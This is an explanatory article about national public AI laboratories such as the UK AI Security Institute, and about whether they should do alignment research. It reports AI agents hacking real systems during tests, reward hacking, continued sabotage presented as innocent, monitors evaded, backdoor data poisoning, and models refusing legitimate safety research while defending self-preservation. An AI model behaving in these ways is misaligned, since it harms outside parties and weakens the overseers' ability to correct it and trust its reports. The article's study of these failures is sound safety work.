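# Publicly funded national AI laboratories as producers of alignment research

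## What public AI laboratories are and what alignment research is

A publicly funded AI laboratory, or public laboratory, is a research body that works on artificial intelligence and gets most of its money from a state. Some are small offices inside a ministry. Others are national research centres that date from the 1930s and 1940s and employ thousands of people. In 2023 the United Kingdom set up a new kind, a government team that examines the risks of frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count ten other countries that have since created something similar.

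Most of these bodies spend much of their effort measuring what the models can do. Some also do alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers and users intend, and to find out whether they do. The companies that build the models, universities and non-profit institutes do alignment research too, and people in the field disagree about who should do it.

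### Alignment research

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, disclosed four incidents that show the kind of failure at issue. Claude models were taking cybersecurity tests, in which a model tries to break into computer systems. Their instructions described the environment as a simulation, but a configuration error gave them internet access, and they broke into outsiders' real systems. One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic (2026) judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued the task recklessly. The company found no attempt at concealment.

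The models failed because they carried on with a task after the situation no longer matched the one their developers had in mind, not because they lacked skill or had been asked to harm a stranger. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, refers to other cases in which AI agents (models that act on their own over many steps) broke out of test environments, entered government systems and bypassed safeguards.

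Researchers study such failures in several ways. One is alignment evaluation, which tests what a model tends to do when it could act against its instructions. For the Anthropic case, a tester might build scenarios with increasingly strong hints that the target is real, and count how often the model stops. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) plans such tests, which it calls "propensity evaluations". Its *Our Research Agenda* lists tendencies towards self-preservation and towards subverting controls among those to measure. It also names two difficulties: bad behaviour may be so rare that a small sample misses it, and a model may detect the test and change its behaviour, which researchers call evaluation awareness. They usually worry that a model will behave well because it recognises a test, but Anthropic's models behaved badly in the real world while treating it as a test.

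Interpretability is research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal computations. One of its simpler tools is the linear probe, a small classifier that looks in a model's internal activity for the pattern that accompanies, for example, deception. Fully explaining a large network would take much more work, so AISI has tried to define narrower targets, such as finding the inputs that would trigger malicious behaviour in a model that otherwise behaves well.

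A third branch, scalable oversight, looks for ways for people to supervise systems more capable than they are. Developers train models partly by rewarding good answers, but once people can no longer tell good answers from merely convincing ones, they will reward both. In one proposal, debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, in the hope that judging an argument is easier than finding the answer. The known weakness is the "obfuscated argument", which a dishonest debater can build in polynomial time but an honest opponent would need exponential time, which grows far faster with the size of the problem, to refute. The judge then hears two confident debaters without being shown the error.

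Theoretical alignment research tries to prove some claims about how AI systems will behave. The AI Security Institute concentrates on what it calls asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that if a process such as training has converged, the resulting system has some property, such as answering honestly. Training can converge on the wrong result when the model never tries the actions that would have earned a better reward, so a guarantee of this type also needs an argument, based partly on experiments, that the model explored enough.

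A safety case puts such pieces together into a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a specified setting. AISI sketched one for a hypothetical agent working inside an AI company, to show that the agent would not leak sensitive data. The argument rests on three claims: that the testers drew out the agent's full ability to steal data, that the protective measures work at least as well in real use as in the tests, and that the developers estimated the remaining probability of a leak conservatively. Any of the three could be false, and the exercise is useful largely because it helps researchers see which evidence they lack.

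That sketch belongs to a neighbouring field called AI control, in which researchers assume that a model may have the wrong goals and try to prevent harm by monitoring the model and restricting what it can access. AISI has separate teams for control and alignment, but both fields deal with models that act against their developers' intentions, so control counts as alignment research here.

Testing a model's capabilities for misuse is not alignment research. AISI's 2025 agenda describes more than 80 automated tests of hacking skill, sessions in which security experts push a model to its limits, and a large set of requests for help with crimes. These measure what a model could do for a person with bad intentions. A model that helps a burglar is doing what its user wants, and the danger comes from the user. Work on safeguards against such users, including attempts to trick models into dropping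 their refusals, is not alignment research either.

Capability tests belong to alignment research when they measure a model's ability to escape training or oversight. AISI built 50 tasks to test whether an AI system could copy itself across the internet. In one of them, the system has to smuggle out a model's weights (the learned numbers that define the model) while completing a legitimate job, without another model noticing. Tests of whether a model deliberately underperforms in evaluations or sabotages safety research also belong here. The boundary is less clear in practice, since the Anthropic incidents occurred in tests of hacking skill but revealed an alignment problem.

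### Kinds of public laboratory

The legal form of a public laboratory determines whom it answers to and whether companies must give it access. The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government institute, a research body within a ministry or agency. It describes itself as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. That description is out of date, because the government merged the department with the business department in July 2026, as Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026) reported. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that AISI has no legal power to compel companies to share their models, so it relies on the companies' goodwill.

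Its American counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), sits one level further down, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) explains that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and concentrates on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Alignment does not appear in that mandate or among the five focus areas that NIST (2026) presented in March. CAISSI is mostly a capability tester in the sense just given, although it has written about models that cheat in tests of AI agents.

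Canada chose a lighter structure. The Canadian AI Safety Institute is a small office in the industry ministry, and much of its research money goes to academics through CIFAR, a charity that has long organised research networks across universities. France's national institute for AI evaluation and security, INESIA, is a federation without legal personality. It coordinates existing bodies, including the computer science institute Inria and the metrology laboratory LNE. Those two had set up an AI evaluation centre in July 2024, according to *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a comparison by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations.

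The European Union's AI Office is a regulator that employs technical staff. It enforces the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, and has an AI safety unit. The Centre for Future Generations argued in 2024 that the office should not count as an AI safety institute, since it alone had regulatory powers and its duty to enforce the law could make it harder to win companies' trust. The Centre described the difference correctly, but in 2024 there was hardly any evidence on whether regulatory powers help or hurt the research.

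Two other kinds of public laboratory are older and larger. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which the city's government backs, trains its own models and releases many of them as open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Its researchers can study the models' internals without needing a company's permission. The US Department of Energy has 17 national laboratories, mostly run by contractors, which work on physics, energy and nuclear weapons. Their best-known AI programme, the Genesis Mission, trains models on federal scientific data to speed up discovery, as BusinessWorld's *Trump aims to boost AI innovation, build platform to harness government data* reported. The programme has had little bearing on alignment so far.

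| Laboratory | Legal form | Parent body | Founded | Main task | Legal power over AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | Institute inside a ministry | Science ministry, part of a merged department since July 2026 | November 2023 | Testing frontier models; research on safeguards, control and alignment | None |
| CAISSI (US) | Centre inside a standards agency | NIST, Commerce Department | November 2023 | Testing for national security risks; voluntary guidelines | None; voluntary agreements |
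| Japan AI Safety Institute | Centre inside a technology agency | Information-technology Promotion Agency | February 2024 | Evaluation methods and standards | None |
| Digital Trust Centre (Singapore) | Existing research centre with a new role | Infocomm Media Development Authority | June 2022; safety institute since May 2024 | Testing; research on safe model design | None |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Government office with a programme run through a charity | Industry ministry; CIFAR | November 2024 | Paying for and coordinating safety research | None |
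| INESIA (France) | Federation of existing bodies | Prime minister's security secretariat and economy ministry | January 2025 | Evaluation and security research | None of its own |
| EU AI Office | Regulator with technical staff | European Commission | 2024 | Enforcing the AI Act; evaluating general-purpose models | Can demand information, evaluate models and seek fines |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | State-backed laboratory | Backing from Shanghai's city government | 2020 | Training models; AI research, including safety | None |
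| US national laboratories | Multi-purpose laboratories | Department of Energy | From 1931 | Physics, energy, nuclear weapons; AI for science | None |

### From the 2023 taskforce to late 2026

The British institute began as a temporary team. The UK government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September, and then turned it into the AI Safety Institute (Araujo, Fort and Guest, *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, 2024). *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026) traces the institute to a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled that the pace of progress had surprised even them. He announced the institute in November 2023 at an international summit at Bletchley Park, and the United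 States announced its own the same month.

Japan followed in February 2024. Araujo and colleagues group these three as a "first wave" of technical bodies inside government that have a clear remit for the safety of advanced AI but no regulatory powers. In May 2024, at a second summit in Seoul, governments launched an international network of such institutes, which first met in San Francisco that November.

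In February 2025, at the Munich Security Conference, the UK replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name, as Kore and Dhawan recount in *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*. Alignment remained part of its work. In a letter to Parliament about the renamed institute, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, wrote that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. A few months later the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (Canada's institute has the same initials). It had become CAISSI by 12 October 2026, when Reuters published *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The international network has also dropped "Safety" from its name, and NIST now lists it as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science.

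Britain's institute has meanwhile moved closer to the centre of government, at least in public. After the July 2026 merger, the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, announced a new vice-chair for AISI in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Leung, previously the institute's chief technology officer, also became security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of statutory powers to access models among the gaps in British law.

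### The other producers, and four points of comparison

Frontier companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train frontier models. They employ alignment researchers and own the models those researchers study. At universities, professors and doctoral students do alignment research in their laboratories, funded mostly by grants. An independent institute is a non-profit research organisation that is not a university, government body or model developer. One example is METR, which measures how well models work as agents. People and money constantly move between these kinds of organisation. For example, AISI's senior staff include former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and AISI funds outside research through grants.

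These producers differ from the public laboratories and from one another in four ways. One is who chooses the research questions. AISI's published agenda allows for changes "informed by government priorities", a company's managers have to consider its products, and an academic has to persuade a grant committee.

Outside researchers also differ in their access to the strongest models. Some get pre-deployment access, which is permission to test a model before its public release. Their depth of access ranges from seeing only a model's answers to working with its weights, training data and training run. Anyone can study an open-weight model in depth, but such models lag behind the strongest closed models. The AI Security Institute found that, on cybersecurity tasks, two leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

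Producers also differ in what they may publish. AISI states that, because of the sensitivity of its work, "we cannot publish the full scope of our methods and research objectives", and companies have trade secrets to protect. University researchers face fewer such limits, unless they agreed to them in exchange for access.

The last matter is regulatory entanglement, which means any tie to those who make or enforce rules that could alter a research body's questions, findings or access. The EU AI Office's mandate includes such a tie. CAISSI's is looser and more recent. Two former officials told the Associated Press, in the article ABC News carried, that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that the centre could soften its findings in deference to the technology industry. That would be a form of regulatory capture, in which an overseer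 comes to serve the industry it oversees. A laboratory with no legal powers can also be open to capture if it depends on companies for its models.

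## The case for governments doing alignment research themselves

In November 2023 the British government's founding paper for its new institute, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, gave Parliament several reasons for a state to do this kind of research. Developers had no common standard for testing their models, and nobody outside the companies could verify the results. Some tests required secret knowledge that only governments had, and ministers could not regulate AI well until they understood it better. The institute would therefore take on research that companies and universities could not do or were not doing.

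The economic argument for public research is that companies may have no good reason to pay for alignment research, even when they are able to do it. The national security argument is that companies may be unable to do some of the work, for example because they lack the intelligence reports needed to judge a threat.

Geoffrey Irving led safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before becoming AISI's chief scientist. In *Why I joined AISI* (2024), he wrote that most people at the companies mean well, but that constant market pressure pushes them to put speed before caution. He also thought that safety research was advancing too slowly compared with AI itself. Araujo and colleagues think that official status probably helped the first government institutes negotiate access to models, since companies that refused risked tougher rules later. It may also have given the institutes access to sensitive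 information held by other agencies and tied their research more closely to the public interest.

Governments can do alignment research without taking over the field. The founding paper left developers responsible for testing their own models, and the institute's research agenda favors solutions that a government-backed body is best placed to deliver.

### Why companies would pay for too little research

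Economists call something a public good when one person's use of it leaves no less for others and its maker cannot easily stop anyone from using it. A published alignment finding fits this definition fairly well. If researchers work out why models cheat during training, every developer can use the discovery, and people who have never used a chatbot benefit too.

Suppose a result costs 30 to produce and is worth 10 to each of five developers. It is worth producing because the developers would gain 50 in total, but a developer that paid for it alone would spend 30 to gain 10. If the five split the cost equally, each would pay 6 and come away with a net gain of 4. But any one of them would do better if the other four paid 7.5 each, because it would then gain the full 10 without paying. If all five reason this way, none of them will pay for the result.

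Counting the public's benefit widens the gap. Suppose the same result also prevents harm worth 20 to people outside the industry. The total benefit is then 70, but the developers would spend at most 50 even if they cooperated perfectly. In general, if each of *n* developers gains *b*, the public gains *s* and the research costs *c*, the result is worth producing whenever *nb* + *s* > *c*, but a developer acting alone pays for it only if *b* > *c*.

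A company that kept the result secret might gain a commercial lead worth more than 30, and would then pay for the research, but its four rivals would go on building models without the result.

Versions of this argument predate the government institutes. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) predicted that companies would underinvest in preventing harm to people who are not their customers. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) applied the idea to one part of alignment, the human preference data used to train models to be harmless. Each developer has an incentive to let others collect this data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that the incentive to prevent harm is weaker when the harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source. For example, the harm would have all three features if a model undermined safety research on its successor without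 being noticed.

Another problem with exploratory research is that most of its cost comes at the start, before anyone knows whether it will work. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) concludes that upfront costs and benefits that spill over to rivals are probably causing an undersupply of exploratory safety research.

The theory does not show how large the shortfall is, and it does not predict one everywhere. Customers want models that follow instructions, so a good deal of alignment research pays for itself. A developer with most of the market would also collect most of the benefit, and might pay the 30 alone. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled one company that supplies a language model to several competing firms, which build products on it. Competition generally pushed those firms to invest more in safety than would have maximised the industry's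 profit, but the supplier could invest too little because it was not paid for the whole benefit. Alignment is largely the supplier's job, so the model gives some support to the public-goods argument, though Tsoy's notion of safety also includes toxicity, misinformation and malicious use.

Governments can also wait for one another to pay for alignment research, because a finding published in London is free to use in Washington and Beijing. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, looked to climate change, nuclear safety and global health for lessons on this kind of problem. Britain had national reasons to go first. In the founding paper, the government hoped the institute would make the country a global hub for safety research and ease the adoption of AI at home. A state can keep those benefits for itself, and they may well influence what it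 funds.

More importantly, the public-goods argument shows that somebody should pool the money, but not that civil servants should do the research. Grants to universities would also work, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes another option, in which the law makes developers join a mutual insurer that funds safety research for all of them. That would amount to collecting 6 from each of the five developers.

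### Reasons to do the research in-house

Supporters of government laboratories therefore need further arguments, and they most often cite independence. When Rishi Sunak launched the institute, the government promised in its announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, that developers would no longer be "marking their own homework". Irving told TIME magazine that even companies that want to put safety above economic pressure "are not in a position where that's easy to do". Researchers on civil service salaries have no shares that lose value when a test goes badly.

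The same is true of most university researchers, so the point favours outsiders in general. Jade Leung, then the institute's chief technology officer, gave a reason to prefer a public body when she told TIME that decisions about how to govern AI should fall to an organisation that is "genuinely representing people". That is a good reason to have a public body make the decisions, but a weaker one to have it run the experiments. Araujo and colleagues also list close ties with industry as a possible threat to the institutes' impartiality.

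Governments have secret information that others cannot get. AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, and can learn from them which attacks hostile states are preparing or which steps in making a weapon are hardest. This information helps a great deal in testing for misuse, but much less in alignment research. Researchers don't need a security clearance to find out whether a model does its work honestly, although secret information might help them estimate how much damage a model could do if it used its hacking skills against its owners.

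The best reason for governments to do alignment research themselves is that they need their own experts. When a company tells a minister that its model is safe, the minister needs an adviser who can judge the evidence, and people who have run safety tests know how those tests can mislead. In his first days at AISI, Irving had to check the technical wording of the safety commitments that companies made at the Seoul summit. Advisers of that quality are hard to hire for advisory work alone. Araujo and colleagues think that the institutes' focus on frontier research may have helped them recruit people like Irving and Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training models on human feedback, who joined the American institute. In Britain, researchers' advice also has a shorter route to ministers than before, as AISI is now part of the Cabinet Office, according to the government's website.

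### Testing whether models sabotage safety research

AISI's record is the best evidence that a government institute can do good alignment research. Its most ambitious project concerns the AI assistants that companies now use in their own research. If such an assistant had goals of its own, it could sabotage safety work on future models without anyone noticing.

AISI published early results in November 2025, and *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) later described the full method. The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-5 and three Claude models from Anthropic (Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5). They could read the Claude models' written reasoning in full, but not GPT-5's.

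Each test put a model in a simulated job as a research assistant at an AI company. Another copy of Sonnet 4.5 ran the simulation, playing the colleague who assigned the work and making up the output of every command the tested model ran. If the tested model refused or became suspicious, the simulator could rewind the conversation and try another approach.

The team built all this on Petri, an open-source testing tool from Anthropic, but found that Petri's scenarios were often unconvincing. For instance, the simulator would generate suspiciously convenient tools or obviously fake command outputs. So the researchers inspected the traffic between Anthropic's servers and Claude Code, the company's coding assistant, worked out how the product was built, and imitated it.

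Every task involved monitoring, changing or improving an AI model. A task might be to produce training data that would make a model less inclined to preserve itself or to report its users to the authorities. The researchers picked these sensitive topics because earlier versions of the Claude models had reacted to them in unusual ways. They added ordinary topics, such as improving performance in mathematics, for comparison. They also varied whether the tested model was working on itself or another model, and whether it worked alone or with a user.

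Souly and colleagues defined sabotage as doing the work badly in a way that would leave the other model less changed than intended, unchanged, or closer to the tested model's own values. A language model graded the transcripts, using notes on what good work and sabotage would look like in each scenario, and flagged a small share of them. The researchers read a subset of the flagged transcripts and found only false alarms, mostly cases in which the tested model had given sensible reasons for an imperfect choice.

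The researchers did not confirm any sabotage by the four models. But without a confirmed example they had trouble tuning the grader, and a person who reads only the transcripts it flags will not find sabotage it missed.

Sonnet 4.5 and the early version of Opus 4.5 often refused to help with the sensitive research, while Opus 4.1 refused much less often and GPT-5 hardly ever did. The models sometimes objected to the research's aim, arguing that self-preservation was valid in certain circumstances or that a model should be able to blow the whistle. At other times they replied that an AI system should not help to train itself without human approval. Self-interest does not seem to explain the refusals, because they were about as common when the research concerned a different model.

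The researchers saw the same behaviour in their own work. Sonnet 4.5 refused to format some text for the study because the research involved deception. In another project, it agreed to help only after a researcher wrote a list of questions and answers explaining why the work mattered, and the early Opus 4.5 still refused. Open refusal is much less dangerous than hidden sabotage, but a model that won't help make its successors easier to control still hinders alignment research.

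All these results depend on whether the models believed in the simulation. The team first counted how often a model brought up the possibility of a test:

| Model | Without written reasoning | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.5% | 36.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (pre-release) | 12.7% | 17.1% |

GPT-5 never mentioned that the job might not be real, but this is weak evidence that it didn't suspect so, because nobody could read its reasoning. Other models often raised the possibility and then carried on as though the job were real, so mentioning it doesn't show that a model believed it.

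The researchers also asked each Claude model directly which of two transcripts came from a test. One was a record of AISI staff working with Claude Code, and the other was the simulator's re-enactment of the same task. The best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the simulator was evidently good at imitating everyday work. The models did much better on the sabotage scenarios, and their reasoning often referred to the high stakes of the request.

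Souly and colleagues doubt that better simulation can fully remove this clue. But they point out that a model doing such sensitive work for real might be equally suspicious, in which case its behaviour in the test would still be a fair guide to how it really behaves.

### Newer models and a real incident

AISI extended the work in April 2026 with *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, which covers 297 scenarios and four newer Claude models: Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and pre-release versions of Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. The researchers again found no spontaneous sabotage. Refusals had almost disappeared in Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, but Kirk, Souly and colleagues report in the full paper of the same title that every model sometimes left a task partly undone.

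How much a result of zero shows depends on the number of trials. If AISI had run each of the 297 scenarios once, and the runs were independent, a model that sabotaged 1% of such tasks would have had about a one in twenty chance of showing no sabotage. More runs would make a low sabotage rate easier to detect, but they would not help with a model that sabotages only when it is confident that nobody is watching.

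The update also introduced a harder test, in which the researchers gave each model a work history that made it appear to have already begun sabotaging the research. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. When the history included reasoning about sabotage and the model continued sabotaging, Mythos Preview presented its work as innocent in 65% of cases, compared with 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and AISI does not know the reason for the difference.

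The test is artificial, but in a real laboratory one model may well take over another's unfinished work. The models rarely detected that the history was not their own. Opus 4.7's perfect score is harder to interpret, because Kirk and colleagues found that model notably more likely than the others to mention that it might be in a test.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, some of the agents in a routine cybersecurity evaluation took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately run the evaluation with access to the open internet and with some of the agents' safety filters off. On 28 July, the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), AISI documented 19 such actions by Anthropic's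 Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

The incident counts against AISI as a careful operator, and the institute has since changed its testing security. It also showed that the sabotage evaluations had been too narrow to cover this failure, since they tested for one kind of misbehaviour in one kind of workplace. AISI did new research after the incident, including an inquiry, published in October, into why Mythos 5 had attempted a software supply chain attack.

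### Sycophancy, shared software and poisoned data

Other parts of the record deal with more ordinary failures, such as sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) studied how sycophancy depends on the user's wording. They wrote 40 yes-or-no questions without clear answers, on hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine. A language model turned each question into ten statements of the same idea, such as a plain claim, a belief or a firm conviction. The team gave the questions and statements, 440 prompts in all, to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two language models graded the answers from 0 to 15.

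Models showed almost no sycophancy when responding to questions, but scored 24 percentage points higher on the sycophancy scale when the same content was phrased as a statement. They agreed more when the user sounded surer, and "I believe" had a stronger effect than "the user believes".

The researchers then tested this as a remedy by having a model turn the user's statement into a question before answering it. They compared the result with a plain instruction not to be sycophantic. In their statistical estimates, where lower numbers mean less sycophancy, untreated statements scored 1.13 and the instruction reduced this to 0.51. Rephrasing and answering in one step gave 0.16, and having a separate model do the rephrasing gave −0.55.

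A developer could adopt this with a line or two of text. However, the evidence comes from single exchanges with artificial prompts, and AISI's *Ask Don't Tell*, a summary from April 2026, acknowledges that real conversations are messier. The grading is another weakness, because GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 marked their own answers as well as each other's, and Sonnet gave much higher sycophancy scores than GPT-5. The advantage of questions still held up under both graders.

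The institute's most widely used product is probably Inspect, a free software framework for building and running evaluations. It handles jobs that every tester faces, such as giving a model tools, managing long conversations and having another model grade the answers. AISI released it in spring 2024 and by that November counted more than 50 contributors, including other government institutes, frontier companies and safety research organisations. JJ Allaire, who created Inspect, said in 2026 that hundreds of users had contributed. The independent institute METR called Inspect "absolutely central" to its evaluations in an AISI announcement. Beaumont (2025) writes in *Our 2025 year in review* that governments, companies and academics use the institute's tools.

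Inspect is close to a textbook public good. All testers need such software, and no company has much to gain from maintaining a version that its rivals can use for free. Still, companies do sometimes give such software away. Anthropic released Petri on the same terms, and AISI built its sabotage tests on Petri.

AISI has also worked directly with companies. Its *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* reports a study with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. Data poisoning means planting documents in a model's training data to corrupt its behaviour, for example by creating a backdoor, a phrase that triggers a hidden response. Researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the data. The study found that about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in every model tested, from 600 million to 13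 billion parameters, even though the largest was trained on over 20 times as much data as the smallest. The backdoors triggered only low-stakes behaviour, as Anthropic noted, so the number may not hold for more dangerous ones.

Beyond these projects, AISI tests the safeguards that companies put on their models and the systems that monitor AI agents at work.

### Which results needed a government

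Irving left AISI in 2026, for family reasons, to start a non-profit alignment organisation. In a farewell essay, *Reflections on AISI*, he wrote that some of the institute's work is good because it happens inside the government, and some is good because AISI is "an independent research org full of talented people". Most of the alignment research described here falls into the second category.

The sycophancy study is useful, but it is poor evidence that the market neglects such questions. Developers have a commercial reason to care about sycophancy, and AISI itself suspects that newer models are less sycophantic because companies trained them to be. A university group could also have done the study, which needed some well-designed prompts and three commercial models.

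The poisoning study was a joint project from the start. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Davies and Gal, 2025) mentions that Anthropic's alignment team and OATML, a machine-learning group at Oxford, took part. The result shows that a government institute can be a good partner, but not that it was indispensable. Inspect needed steady funding and a sponsor willing to let everyone use it. A foundation could have provided both, though in 2024 a government provided them.

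It is less clear whether the sabotage evaluations needed a public laboratory. Anthropic had the models and the basic tool, and in 2025 it had published its own report on the risk of sabotage. An independent institute with the same access could have built the same simulation. Even the records of everyday work came from AISI's staff using a commercial product. But a company could hardly have tested a rival's unreleased model, or expected outsiders to trust its verdict on its own model. Official status may have helped AISI get early versions and full reasoning, as Araujo and colleagues suggest, but AISI did not get GPT-5's reasoning, and the April update covered only Claude models. A public laboratory that compared all the leading developers on equal terms would have a much stronger claim to be irreplaceable.

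A government was needed mostly to use the findings. Beaumont describes exercises with national security agencies to prepare officials for new AI capabilities, and Irving reports seeing technical research inform policy decisions, often out of public view. Outsiders cannot easily check these claims. If they are true, the benefit of in-house research comes partly from officials hearing about it, and a list of publications will understate that benefit.

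### The objection that companies already publish safety research

Companies publish a great deal of alignment research, including findings that embarrass them. After the 2026 break-ins, Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts flagged by a first scan, to check for other cases the company had missed. It reported the result along with its judgement that the models had misbehaved. OpenAI disclosed that models of its GPT-6 Astra class could evade the monitors that read their reasoning, at least when testers instructed them to. Such disclosures count against a crude version of the public-goods argument, in which companies fund no research that others can use.

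The argument holds even if companies fund and publish some alignment research. A developer will pay for any result that is worth more to it than it costs, and may then publish it to attract researchers or reassure customers. In the earlier example, a developer would fund the result that cost 8 but not the one that cost 30. The volume of published work therefore reflects the cheap or profitable results and can't show how many others went unfunded. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) is more useful because it examines which topics companies are likely to pursue, as a first step towards deciding what governments and philanthropists should support. Irving's impression is that company safety teams draw on a fairly narrow set of strategies. Nobody has measured the shortfall directly, so this half of the reply rests on theory and the testimony of insiders.

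The other half of the case is that governments can check developers' safety claims. OpenAI reported that, in its own alignment evaluations, GPT-6 Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. In September 2026 AISI published a simulation in which Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. These findings can both be true, since a model may improve on average and get worse at one thing. But anyone who relied on OpenAI's overall result would have missed what AISI found. AISI's test was valuable because it came from outside OpenAI, though an outside group other than a government could also have run it.

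## The case for leaving alignment research to the companies that build the models

AISI's researchers generally get a model when its developer has almost finished it. By then the company has chosen the training tasks, decided which behaviour to reward and watched the model change. Most alignment methods change the training process, so the people who run it are the first to see which methods succeed and can use what they learn in the next run. The companies also hold the models, the data, the computing power and the records of what went wrong. On this view, companies should do the alignment research, while governments test the finished models and set standards.

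The developers do not claim that all alignment research should be left to them. Google DeepMind (2025) called its approach to safety systematic and comprehensive, but offered it as a starting point for conversations with the wider industry. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) comes closer to the argument from training. The company wrote that lasting progress requires "understanding how misalignment arises in the first place", and it looked for the causes in its own training tasks.

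The AI Security Institute accepts part of this division of labour. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) notes that risks now emerge earlier, while companies are still developing a model. The institute offers its expertise to an industry-wide effort on standards and does not want to impose requirements on developers, but it continues to do its own research.

### What developers learn during training

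In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The task, tools and grader form an "environment". If the grader has a flaw, the model may learn to exploit it, for example by changing the test that a program must pass instead of repairing the program. Researchers call this reward hacking. Someone who sees only the finished model may notice reward hacking but will struggle to find out which environment caused it.

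Anthropic caught one such habit forming in February 2026, during the training of Claude Mythos Preview. The model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that had no reviewer, and adding excessive caveats to collect a reward meant for honesty. The company discarded three days of training, went back to an earlier version of the model and changed the training environments.

In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the system that ran them. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults such as broken tasks and openings for reward hacking.

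Anthropic then deliberately trained a model on 80 of its faulty environments, each of which models had exploited or reviewers had judged exploitable. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment, attacked outside systems and tampered with its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor several of the company's public models behaved as badly. The comparison is good evidence that reward hacking in training can spread to other kinds of misconduct, although another language model simulated the results of every action. An outsider could build flawed environments for a similar test, but only a developer has a collection from its real training runs.

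Companies can also act quickly on what they find. Within about a month of disclosing the first three break-ins, Anthropic was using a classifier that blocked escape attempts during its internal cybersecurity tests and alerted a person.

Outsiders can still study training. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Apollo Research, an independent institute, led the work, with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research.

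Some outside researchers don't need a company's help. Apollo and OpenAI devised a test for "reward seekers", models that come to care more about pleasing the grader than about the task. They took versions of a model from different stages of reinforcement learning and used invented documents to teach each one what the grader liked and what some other authority, such as the user or the law, liked. Then they tracked whom the model tried to please. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the test on Olmo 3, an open model whose makers had published versions from before and after this training, and did not find the effect. One failed replication on a different model does not refute the original result, but it suggests that the effect is not universal, which a company that tested only its own models might have missed.

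### Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning

Researchers read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called this a promising but fragile way to oversee AI and urged developers to consider how their decisions might damage it. Penalising a model for what it writes can do such damage, because a model penalised for writing about a shortcut may stop taking the shortcut or may only stop writing about it.

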